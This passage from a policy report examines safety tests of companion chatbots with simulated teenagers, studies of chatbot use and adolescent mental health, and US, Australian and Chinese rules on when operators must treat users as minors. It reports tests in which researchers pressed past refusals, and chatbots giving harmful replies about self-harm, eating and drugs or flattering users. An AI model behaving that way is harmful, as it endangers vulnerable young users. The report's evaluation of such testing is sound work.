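The way failures were counted matters more than anything else in the table. Mock and colleagues recorded a failure if a model failed in any version of a scenario, so a model that handled a teenager well in five versions and badly in a sixth still failed. Their other figures suggest how much this rule raises the failure rate. Without added instructions, models failed 19.9% of the time with teenagers who accepted help and 23.7% with those who declined it, about half the headline rate of 43.3%. Operators and campaigners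 could therefore quote very different rates, all of them accurate.

A single question tests whether a model will give dangerous material on request, while a long conversation tests whether it keeps refusing when the user persists and whether it recognizes a danger revealed gradually. In the Center's case studies, ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer to only 36, even with 20 attempts at each. The Center suggests that hidden settings in the app may have made ChatGPT more compliant. A simpler explanation is that the Center's researchers argued with refusals in the app but not through the interface.

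The researchers also deliberately tried to elicit harmful responses. The Center's staff took up ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing a chat when they thought this might produce new harmful content. Juneja and Lomidze wrote scenarios in which the user asks for encouragement to do something dangerous. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting percentage depends on the scenarios as much as on the chatbot.

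Human and model graders make different mistakes. The Center's staff used a broad test, counting a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, and the Center campaigns on the subject. However, a second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

Model graders are cheaper and more consistent, but their accuracy figures can overstate how well they grade. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 86.8% of the 250 Replika exchanges they checked. But if only about 15% of those replies were harmful, as in the full set, a grader that labelled every reply harmless would have scored about 85%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements in Mock and colleagues' test, but most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about how well the chatbot had responded, agreement was 0.66 on a scale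 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

The clinicians did not agree especially well with one another either, scoring 0.55 on the same scale across all the judgements. They found it hard to decide how far a chatbot should probe for risk before it gives the teenager new worries. A competent clinician would therefore have defended some of the replies that these tests record as failures.

Most of these figures come from tests that didn't clearly tell the system the user's age. When Mock and colleagues did, the failure rate fell by more than 18 percentage points. But their instructions also told the models how to behave, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the age alone. A teenager whose age goes undetected may get the same bad replies as an apparent adult. Still, a bad reply to an apparent adult is weak evidence that the operator has broken section 6 of Connecticut's act, because that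 section depends on what the operator knows or has reason to believe about the user's age.

### What the tests can tell about real use

A simulated-user test can show that a failure is possible and that it happens repeatedly. It can also compare two products on similar conversations, or one product before and after a change. An operator that has seen a published test of its own app will struggle to claim later that the problem was unforeseeable.

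Tests with simulated users cannot show how often real teenagers receive harmful replies. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is a crisis, and a chatbot fails in half of those. It then fails in one of every 2,000 conversations overall, which an operator might describe as a very good record, although a teenager in crisis still has a one in two chance of getting a bad response. Only the operator can calculate the overall rate, because it has the logs.

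Simulated teenagers also differ from real ones. Clinicians who reviewed GPT-5.6 Terra's portrayal of teenagers rated it "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but Mock and colleagues did not ask any adolescents. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play their users partly because it rarely broke off a sensitive conversation. A real 15-year-old may get bored, close the app or go and find a friend, so in that respect the tests probably overstate the danger.

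In another respect, the tests probably understate the risk. Twenty exchanges is very little compared with the seven months Adam Raine spent using ChatGPT. None of these tests followed a user for months while the chatbot's memory collected notes about skipped meals or drinking, and a simulated user isn't attached to the chatbot, so its approval doesn't matter to them. The tests also examine only the chatbot's replies, so they can't show whether those replies would have changed what anyone did.

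The results also go out of date quickly, because operators change models and filters without announcing it and Character.AI is about to change owners. The most useful test for a parent or regulator would be to check a current companion app for all three harms, using an account that the operator already treats as a minor's, but none of the tests described here did that.

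## Whether chatbot use worsens or improves young people's health

No study appears to have shown that companion chatbots raise or lower the rate of self-harm, disordered eating or drug use among teenagers. Only studies of real users can show whether chatbots have these effects, and few of them include minors. The research suggests that unhappy teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots, and most young people who ask one for mental health advice say it helped.

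### What teenagers report

In a 2026 survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Nagata, Hur and colleagues report these figures in their research review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2026).

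It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all teenagers surveyed or only of those who had used a chatbot. Florida Atlantic University's press release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, describes the survey's overall harm figure both ways, with 47.1% having experienced at least one of 13 harms. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats that figure as a share of users. If the 14.7% is also a share of users, it comes to about 9% of all teenagers surveyed.

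Even 9% would be close to two million American teenagers, but that percentage may be too high. The survey recorded what teenagers remembered, not what the chatbot wrote, and some may have counted a villain's lines in a role-play. Its other figures are also high. Nearly half of the users, or about 30% of the whole sample, said they had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support, compared with 12% in Pew's survey. Some teenagers also tick shocking answers as a joke, which can badly inflate the figure for a rare experience. That might help explain why boys and 13-year-olds reported more harm, although 13-year-olds may really be more exposed. Still, joke answers could account for the whole 9% only if many teenagers gave them.

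McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the source of the finding that one in five young people have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. They surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of those who had asked for advice, 25.0% found it very helpful and 66.7% somewhat helpful, but these percentages are based on only 184 people, 78 of them adults. The researchers warn that users may have rated advice as helpful because it flattered them. They did not ask what anyone did with the advice.

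In the survey, 27.7% of respondents who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. This is some evidence that chatbots are not mainly replacing doctors, because if they were, one would expect less chatbot use among young people who had seen a physician. But people with serious problems may look for help everywhere, and some of them might have seen a doctor sooner without the chatbot.

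### Why a correlation says so little here

Teenagers who confide in chatbots tend to be unhappier than those who don't. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Only 39 (2.4%) had had a social or supportive conversation with a chatbot in the past month. They were significantly lonelier than their classmates and felt less supported, and they tended to start chatting when they were lonely or in a bad mood. *Study Shows AI Chatbots Heighten Risky Media Consumption in German Children* (osna.fm) covers a German survey in which about a third of young people with depressive symptoms told chatbots things they would otherwise tell only close friends or nobody.

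Depression could be more common among teenagers who use chatbots even if chatbots had no effect on it, because depressed teenagers may be more likely to use them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are depressed. If half of the depressed teenagers and a quarter of the others confide in a chatbot, 100 of the 300 users are depressed (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%). A survey would find depression more than twice as common among users, even though the chatbot had no effect. If the chatbot had cured 20 of its depressed users, the survey would still find depression in 27% of users and 14% of non-users.

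Something else in a teenager's life can also cause both the distress and the chatbot use. In the cross-sectional study *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had suffered more emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. A boy whose father screams at him might become anxious and turn to a chatbot for calm conversation.

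Researchers sometimes try to work out whether chatbot use causes distress or results from it by looking at why people use chatbots. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. This can help a paediatrician decide what to ask a patient, but it doesn't show which came first, because lonely people have more reason to look for company.

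In Reddit posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, teenagers said their attachment to Character.AI had harmed their daily lives. But some left the app once their offline lives improved, which suggests that loneliness had kept them using it. Mock and colleagues note that it is unclear how common such attachments are among adolescents or what effect they have.

### Studies that follow people over time

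One way to find out whether dependence on AI or poor mental health came first is to survey the same people twice. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is the main study to have done this with adolescents. It surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn semesters of 2022. It measured depression, anxiety and "AI dependence", which included signs such as trying and failing to cut down on AI use.

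Students' depression in the spring predicted their AI dependence in the autumn, with a standardised coefficient of 0.104. A student whose depression score was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five-sixths of the class) later scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on dependence. The coefficient for anxiety was 0.078. AI dependence in the spring barely predicted depression or anxiety in the autumn, with both coefficients at 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. Students who used AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone tended to become more dependent.

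Nagata and colleagues rely too heavily on this result when they conclude that distress more consistently precedes AI use than follows it. In 2022 most of these students would have been thinking of voice assistants such as Siri, which people rarely confide in. The paper's description of the questionnaire also lists ChatGPT and Ernie Bot as examples, but neither had been released by that spring, so either the dates or the description must be slightly wrong. The study didn't measure self-harm, eating or drug use. It is decent evidence that unhappy adolescents turn to conversational technology, but it gives very little reason to think that a 2026 companion app is harmless.

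The best long-term study of a companion app, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed adults. It surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, aged 18 to 90, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively they used the app, whether they used it for companionship, how much they disclosed, and their well-being.

People who used the app heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were using it heavily at the second survey had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Multiplying these two associations gives a tiny indirect effect of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The direct link between early use and later well-being was not statistically significant.

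Chatbot use may not have caused even this tiny effect. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same second survey, so their order is as uncertain as in a one-off survey. Someone who lost a job between the two surveys might have become unhappy, stopped going out and talked to a chatbot more. Almost 63% of the original sample also dropped out, and the heaviest users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to the people who didn't return.

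A few people could also have been badly hurt without changing the average much. If the app left most users unaffected but caused a crisis in one in a thousand, a study of 439 people would probably miss it.

### Randomised trials

People who seek out chatbots may differ from those who don't, a problem that trials avoid by assigning chatbot use at random. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one such trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

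That is mildly reassuring about a few weeks of use by people who didn't choose the app. But with roughly 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. It is also weak evidence about a 14-year-old who picks a persona he adores and talks to it for ten months.

In a larger trial, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to chat. The link between time and loneliness is therefore only a correlation, although people often cite the trial as proof that chatbots make users lonely. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) repeats the finding and rightly adds that it doesn't automatically generalise to adolescents.

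The strongest trials showing benefits tested therapeutic chatbots, which deliver structured exercises. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, most randomised trials involve chatbots of this kind, and some of them reduce symptoms in the short term. The evidence on companion chatbots is mostly observational. An operator that cites the therapy trials to defend a companion persona is relying on evidence about a different product.

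An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers assign depressed 14-year-olds to a companion app, but it might let them pay heavy users to stop for a month, as researchers have done with social media. Character.AI also created a natural experiment when it restricted chats for under-18s but not for adults. Comparing the health of 17-year-olds who lost their companions with that of 18-year-olds who kept them would probably reveal more than another survey, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

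### The young people who say it helped

The best-known evidence of benefit is now old. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an adults-only app that ran on a much older model than today's. About 30 of them (3%) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

The study had no comparison group, and students whom the app had harmed were probably less likely to still be using it and answering surveys about it. But a suicidal crisis is often short, and it is quite believable that a conversation at the right moment helped someone get through one. Anyone who dismisses these 30 accounts because nobody can know what would have happened without the app should be just as suspicious of the lawsuits' claims that chatbots caused harm.

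Some adolescents who injure themselves describe smaller benefits. In the interview study *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, one participant called chatbots "dull and stupid sometimes" but "surprisingly helpful when you have nobody else to talk to". Another described online communities where people compete over how badly they have hurt themselves. For a teenager choosing between ChatGPT and a group like that, ChatGPT may well be safer, despite its failures in tests.

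Lonely people may benefit most from companion chatbots and also face the greatest risk. *I am here for you* (2025) found that chatbots with a warm, relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that, among Japanese adults, the link between using a companion and higher well-being was strongest for the loneliest. It also cites studies that tie intensive use to lower well-being. It is unknown whether lonely 15-year-olds resemble the Japanese adults or the people in those other studies.

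### Disordered eating and substance use

The evidence on disordered eating is limited, and much of it isn't about conversations with chatbots. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of Mexican youth in which those who used generative AI more were less satisfied with their bodies, and a study of 600 Pakistani students that found the same association with exposure to AI-generated content. The second result may be about flawless fake photographs, which are very different from a chatbot praising someone for skipping a meal. Neither study shows whether the exposure to AI came before the body dissatisfaction, which is a risk factor for eating disorders rather than a diagnosis.

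There is almost no evidence on how chatbots affect young people's substance use. The review by Nagata and colleagues has no section on it. In the Hinduja and Patchin survey, 18.7% said a chatbot had encouraged unethical or illegal behaviour, which could mean underage drinking or cheating on an essay. The closest thing to causal evidence is an experiment, also cited in the review, in which adolescents took more risks after a virtual character encouraged them to and fewer after one discouraged them. It shows that virtual characters can influence teenagers' choices, at least for a short time.

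Section 6 of Connecticut's law gives disordered eating and substance use the same weight as self-harm. The case for including them rests on tests of what chatbots write and on common sense about encouraging a child to starve or take drugs. That is probably enough to justify a safeguard, but research has not measured the damage from chatbots in these two areas.

### What OpenAI's figures on suicidal users mean

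In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

The number is so large because ChatGPT has so many users. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, or even that its users are more suicidal than other people. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 government survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide. That survey covered a year and a broader set of thoughts, so its figure was bound to be higher. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many suicidal users never tell ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts, or hint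 at them too vaguely for OpenAI to count them.

The estimate also combined all ages, so it doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million were minors. Applying 0.15% to the number of teenage users would be a guess, since teenagers may confide more than adults do, or less directly. The estimate does show that OpenAI can recognise many of these conversations, at least when it analyses them afterwards. A large operator would therefore struggle to argue that the detection required by section 5 of Connecticut's act is impossible.

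Researchers don't know what happens to these users next. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, whose authors work for the human-run service Crisis Text Line, found no research that had followed young people to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or whether they get treatment. It cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, even though the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. Researchers also have not established that texting with a human counsellor reduces suicidal thoughts, though it does reduce distress in the short term. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots issue, but those reports won't show whether anyone called.

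## When an operator knows or has reason to believe a user is a minor

Section 6 protects a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date only if the operator has some other reason to think she is a minor. Other states require more or less of the operator, so the same girl can count as a minor in one state and an adult in another.

Suppose a user named Nora registers for a companion app using a birth date that makes her 19. Over the next three weeks, she asks for help with her tenth-grade geometry homework and complains about her mother's ten o'clock curfew. American tenth-graders are usually 15 or 16, but she could still be an adult who is finishing school late or role-playing a schoolgirl. The operator's software has recorded both remarks, but no employee has read them.

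| Trigger | Where it applies | Must the operator look for minors? | Does Nora count as a minor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | California's SB 243; federal children's privacy law (under 13 only) | No | Probably not |
| Wilful disregard | Colorado's privacy law | No, but it can't ignore clear information | Only if the operator noticed the remarks and ignored them |
| Knows or has reason to believe | Connecticut, Oregon | No, but it must draw reasonable conclusions from what it has | Probably, though Connecticut has a defence |
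| Duty to estimate age | Colorado; Georgia for some features | Yes | In Colorado, probably, unless a further check shows she is an adult |
| Determine age or protect everyone | California's Adam's Law | Only if it doesn't protect everyone | She gets the protections if everyone does |

### Actual knowledge

California's SB 243 adds safeguards for minors when operators "know a user is a minor", according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. On the usual reading, this means actual knowledge that a particular user is a minor.

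The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) uses a similar test. It covers services aimed at children under 13, and other services whose operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces COPPA, has long advised that a general-audience service need not investigate its users' ages, but the service does acquire that knowledge if a child gives an age or school grade that puts them under 13. COPPA would not cover Nora, who is too old, and it regulates data collection, not what a chatbot may write.

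Under SB 243, Nora's operator would argue that it had a birth date showing she was 19 and that nobody had read her remarks. A lawyer for her family would point to the saved note. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but there is little law on whether it knows what its software has recorded. The operator's position would be much weaker if a classifier had labelled her "probably under 18" and the company had used that label to choose her advertisements.

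SB 300, a follow-up bill, proposed changing SB 243's threshold to "actual knowledge that a user is a minor". A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis describes this as expanding the law's protections, even though actual knowledge is normally the hardest trigger to prove. The reason may be that another California law gives "actual knowledge" an unusually broad meaning.

### When an age signal counts as knowledge

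That other law is California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which applies from January 2027. When a family sets up a phone, laptop or tablet, the device will ask a parent for the child's age, and nobody has to show photo ID. The device maker then tells apps which of four age brackets the user is in, according to The Record's *California enacts age verification, chatbot laws*: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 and 17, or adult.

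This message to the app is an age signal. The act requires an app's developer to request the signal, and treats a developer that receives it as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it. This knowledge also applies to other versions of the same product, so a signal from Nora's phone would count when she logs in on the website.

If Nora's mother entered Nora's real age when setting up the phone, the operator has actual knowledge that Nora is a minor, even if Nora typed a different birth date into the app. SB 243's safeguards for minors should then apply.

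But suppose Nora uses an old tablet that her aunt registered as an adult's. The operator receives a signal that she is over 18. The act requires developers to treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless they have "clear and convincing" internal information that it is wrong, in which case they must rely on that information. Two remarks about homework and a curfew probably fall short of that standard, but a plain statement that she is 15, repeated over several weeks, might meet it. When a teenager uses a borrowed device, the operator could therefore be better protected with the signal than without it.

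The act does not govern users in Connecticut. If an app receives signals about them anyway, a signal that Nora is under 16 would give the operator at least a reason to believe she is a minor, and a signal that she is an adult would support the operator's defence. The California system may also be challenged in court. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* suggests that COPPA could override some of its requirements. Courts have not yet fully examined that question.

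### Wilful disregard

Colorado's privacy law protects a consumer whom a company "actually knows or willfully disregards is a minor" (National Law Review, *Colorado Publishes Proposed Amendments to Colorado Privacy Act Rules Regarding Minors*, 2025). A company willfully disregards a user's age when it ignores clear information that the user is a minor.

This trigger would apply if one of the operator's moderators read Nora's chats, concluded that she was in high school and closed the file without acting. It might also apply if managers had told staff never to record a user's age. It probably wouldn't apply to an operator that never noticed two remarks among millions of messages. Proving wilful disregard often takes internal emails or a former employee's testimony, because it depends on why the company failed to act.

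### Reason to believe

The Connecticut and Oregon laws use the words "knows, or has reason to believe". Tobey and colleagues found that most of the twelve state laws apply their extra duties when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

American injury law distinguishes "reason to know" from "should know." A person has reason to know a fact if the information they already have would lead a reasonable person to infer it. "Should know" can also include a duty to find out. Connecticut's wording is closer to "reason to know," so an operator there apparently need not search for minors, but it can't ignore obvious conclusions from information it already has.

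It is less clear what information an operator "has". Nora's messages are stored on its servers along with billions of others. Her two remarks are also in the notes that the software adds to every conversation with her, so the operator is already using them and can hardly argue that it didn't have them. It would have a better argument about a single remark from a year ago that the software never saved in those notes.

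Whether the remarks are enough depends partly on who uses the app. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five accounts with a stated age of 19 belongs to a minor, and that 30% of those minors but only 1% of the adults mention both tenth-grade homework and a parent's curfew. Out of 1,000 such accounts, 60 minors and 8 adults would mention both, so a user who did would have about an 88% chance of being a minor. If only one account in 50 belonged to a minor, the chance would fall to about 38%. The operator of an app that is popular with teenagers should therefore take such remarks more seriously than the operator of an app with hardly any young users. Connecticut's act does not specify how likely it must be that a user is a minor.

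### Connecticut's defence for apparent adults

In Connecticut, Nora's operator could also argue that it "knew, or had reason to believe", before providing the companion, that she was an adult. If so, it did not violate the main rule in section 6 of the act.

The birth date she typed gives the operator some reason to believe she is an adult, but it is weak evidence because operators know that teenagers lie about their age to open accounts. An identity check or an adult age signal would be much stronger evidence. The act doesn't mention self-declared ages, so an operator can at least argue that a birth date is enough when nothing contradicts it.

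In Nora's case something does contradict the birth date, and the wording of the defence gives no clear answer, partly because "before" could refer to the day she opened her account or to the start of each conversation. On the first reading, the birth date would protect the operator permanently, even if she later wrote that she was 15. A court would probably resist that result. The defence also covers "operating" a companion for a user, which is a continuing activity, so the more natural reading is that the operator must judge her age by what it knows at the time of each conversation.

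But under this reading, the defence would almost never matter. If "reason to believe" means the conclusion a reasonable operator would draw from all the facts, nobody can have reason to believe both that Nora is a minor and that she is an adult. An operator that reasonably concluded she was an adult would not have broken the rule, so it would need the defence only if it somehow knew otherwise. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a statute pointless, so the operator's lawyers will argue that the defence must be meant for cases with evidence on both sides, and that the operator should win those cases. On that view, the birth date outweighs the homework and the curfew.

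The attorney general could answer that legislatures often add a clause just to reassure businesses. If any typed birth date were enough, the words "has reason to believe" would do nothing for teenagers who lie about their age, who need them most. This seems the better argument, but the text doesn't settle the question, and no court can have ruled on a provision that takes effect in January. An operator would be taking a risk if it kept relying on the birth date as evidence built up that the date was false.

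The Connecticut General Assembly also limited the defence to the main rule on safeguards. The defence does not cover the separate duty to offer minors and parents tools for managing screen time and account settings. An operator that had reason to believe Nora was a minor could defeat a claim about safeguards and still be liable for not offering the tools. It can avoid this by offering them to everyone.

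One duty in section 5 applies regardless of what the operator knows about a user's age. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must tell users they are talking to an AI, through either a permanent written notice on screen or periodic reminders. Reminders are due at least every hour for users under 18 and every three hours for adults. The schedule depends on the user's real age, so an operator that put Nora on the adult schedule would apparently break the rule, however convincing the birth date she gave. An operator can easily avoid this problem by using the permanent notice, which is the same for all ages.

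### Colorado's duty to estimate age

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to estimate their users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. The act doesn't require the attorney general to write rules about this, but his office decided that rules would make the duties clearer, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

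Rule 9 of the August 2026 draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, describes what an acceptable method must do. Among other things, the operator would have to:

- rely on more than a user's stated age, its own terms of service, or a payment method that minors can also use;
- offer some choice of method, so that government ID is never the only one;
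- test the method and show that it is reasonably effective at identifying under-18s, with accuracy in line with the industry's;
- use age signals from devices and app stores, without wilfully disregarding reliable evidence that a signal is wrong;
- reassess its estimate when new information appears, including information from conversations;
- have a process for responding to reports that a user is a minor or gave a false age;
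- collect only the data it needs for this purpose, use the data for nothing else unless a law requires it, and delete it promptly.

The draft gives examples of generally accepted methods. An operator could follow the international age-assurance standard ISO/IEC 27566, match an identity document to a live photo or video, or examine the online history attached to a verified email address. It could also use a cryptographic proof, which lets a user show that they are an adult without revealing anything else about themselves. To decide whether a method is commercially reasonable, the department would consider the operator's size and resources and the cost of the available methods.

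In Colorado, an operator can't conclude from an inconclusive age check that a user is not a minor. Doubt about a user's age therefore counts against the operator there, whereas in Connecticut it may help the operator's defence.

The draft also lists factors for deciding whether an operator wilfully disregarded "clear and convincing information" that a user was a minor. Some concern the operator's conduct, such as ignoring complaints from parents or using a sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date. Others concern what the user writes, such as "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations" or "consistently occupying a child role" in conversations about parents and children.

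Nora's remarks about homework and her curfew fit those descriptions almost exactly. Two remarks in three weeks might not be "recurring" or "consistent", but under Colorado law the operator also has duties that don't depend on wilful disregard. It should already have estimated her age by some method other than the birth date, and her remarks are new information that should make it reassess. If it still can't tell whether she is a minor, it can't rely on that result to treat her as an adult, so in practice it would have to ask for better evidence or give her the minor's version.

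One factor is whether the operator failed to ascertain or verify the user's age at all. This is a significant change from the ordinary meaning of wilful disregard, because an operator that never checked has no clear information to ignore. Several other factors are hints rather than clear and convincing information. An operator accused under this rule could argue that the department had lowered the act's standard. However, these are only factors to consider, and none proves wilful disregard by itself. The August draft was plainly unfinished, since it includes the factor on conversations twice.

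The department issued a revised draft of the rules on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October, but it does not appear to have published an adopted version by early December. The October draft renumbered some rules, so Rule 9 is probably now Rule 10, and its wording may have changed. The duty to estimate age comes from the act itself, so it begins on 1 January even if the rules are late.

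Businesses at the hearing complained about the short time to prepare and about conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise neither binds the department nor defines either term (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). He has a point, because an operator can't tell from that phrase whether mishandling one account like Nora's would be an enforcement priority. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules.

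Georgia also requires age estimation, but Tobey and colleagues explain that this applies only where estimation is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. An operator whose chatbot can't produce such content may have no duty to estimate Nora's age, even if the chatbot responds badly to self-harm.

### Protecting everyone instead

Under California's Adam's Law, an operator can determine its users' ages or give every user the protections for children. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists age assurance among the law's requirements, along with default settings that only a parent can change.

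If Nora's operator gives every user the protections meant for minors, it doesn't need to know whether she is 15 or 19, or analyse her homework to find out. This would suit a general assistant or a study helper, because most adult users would hardly notice the difference. It would suit a romantic companion app much less, because its adult customers pay for what a child's version would leave out, so those apps will probably choose to determine ages.

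### Not looking, and looking at everyone

Duties that depend on what an operator knows about a user's age can reward the operator for not finding out. An operator that saves notes about school, trains a classifier to recognise teenagers and reads parents' complaints builds up evidence that it knew, while a competitor that asks for a birth date and deletes everything else has little to hand over in a lawsuit. This strategy is less useful under a "reason to believe" standard than under an actual knowledge standard, but the operator still largely decides what information it keeps.

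An operator that avoids learning the ages of teenagers like Nora can also leave them less safe. It can't give its model the kind of teen-safety instructions that reduced failures in Mock and colleagues' test unless it uses them for every user.

The main objection to requiring operators to look for minors is that they would have to check adults too. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Colorado that it favoured "practical age-estimation methods" that safeguard privacy and free expression. Its members would have to pay for the checks, but the concern is real. Many people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. A man who wants to talk about his drinking may give up if the app first asks for his driving licence, and a leak could connect his name to the conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026), a privacy think tank, asked Colorado to leave operators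 some flexibility in how they estimate age.

How much surveillance the duty involves depends on how the operator assesses age. A companion app's software already processes every message to reply, and section 5 of Connecticut's act requires it to detect signs of suicide and self-harm. A classifier that also looks for signs of age doesn't show the messages to anyone new, but it does create an estimate of the user's age, which could be wrong and which the operator could sell or leak. An identity check or face scan involves more surveillance because it collects information the operator didn't have.

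Colorado's draft tries to protect users' privacy by restricting what operators collect and how long they keep it. But it requires operators to reassess ages using conversations, behaviour and payment methods, which means monitoring users for as long as they have accounts. The draft does not explain how an operator should do both. A reasonable compromise would be to discard the evidence after each check and keep only the resulting age category.

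The surveillance argument weighs strongly against demanding ID from every user but only weakly against using information the operator already holds. It gives Nora's operator no good reason to ignore its own note that she is in tenth grade. For apps built around intimate conversation, a duty to estimate age seems justified if the operator starts with the information it has and asks for documents only when the user disputes the result. Adults who write like teenagers would bear most of the inconvenience. California's alternative is better still when an operator can give everyone the safer version without losing much, because it requires no information about age.

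### Australia and China

Australia's rules depend mainly on what a chatbot can produce, and much less on what the operator knows. They are industry codes that companies drafted and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registered in 2025. Since March 2026 they have covered companion chatbots that can generate sexual material or material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Broadly, the operator of a high-risk service must either check that users are adults before giving them access to such material or stop the chatbot from generating it. A typed birth date is not an adequate check. Nora's remarks would matter less in Australia, because the operator should have acted before she made them.

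China's approach is closer to Colorado's but gives parents more control. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to be able to recognise minors, and to switch suspected minors to a special mode with time limits and reminders that the chatbot is not a person. Users could appeal if the provider had misjudged them. Providers also needed a guardian's explicit consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. The final measures appear to have taken effect in July 2026 and to go further, banning virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors.

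Under the draft, suspicion would have been enough to move Nora into the minors' mode, and she would have had to show that she was 19. She would also have found it harder to lie about her age, because Chinese online services generally require users to register with a phone number linked to their real identity. But this also ties a teenager's most private conversations to an account the authorities can trace.

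## How operators estimate a user's age

China's phone registration makes it harder for users to lie about their age. American operators have no equivalent, so they ask for a birth date, check an identity document, scan a face, read an age signal from the user's device, or predict age from how the person uses the chatbot. Large operators tend to combine several methods, because the cheap ones are easy to fool and the reliable ones collect sensitive data.

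### Birth dates and identity documents

Asking users to type in their birth date intrudes very little on their privacy, but a teenager can get past the check by entering an earlier year. Ofcom has ruled that this method can't count as a highly effective age check under British law, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*. Its error rate probably depends on what users would lose by answering honestly. A 16-year-old has a strong reason to lie if the app shuts out minors, but less reason if it only gives them a more careful version.

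For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and often takes a live selfie, which software compares with the photo on the document. The document gives an exact date of birth, so the check can distinguish users just over 18 from those just under. Errors come from forged documents, borrowed documents, and older friends or relatives who agree to take the check for the user. The selfie should stop a teenager who uses a parent's licence without the parent's help.

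Checking government ID collects the most sensitive data. Some adults also have no government ID, as ITIF points out, so they would fail the check.

### Estimating age from a face

Face estimation also starts with a selfie, but it doesn't need to identify the person. The software finds the face, checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and passes the image to a neural network trained on faces of known age. The network returns an estimate, such as 21.4 years.

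The best public accuracy figures come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's tests on millions of official photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. By August 2025 the results covered 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration-office photographs, the average gap between estimated and real age ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

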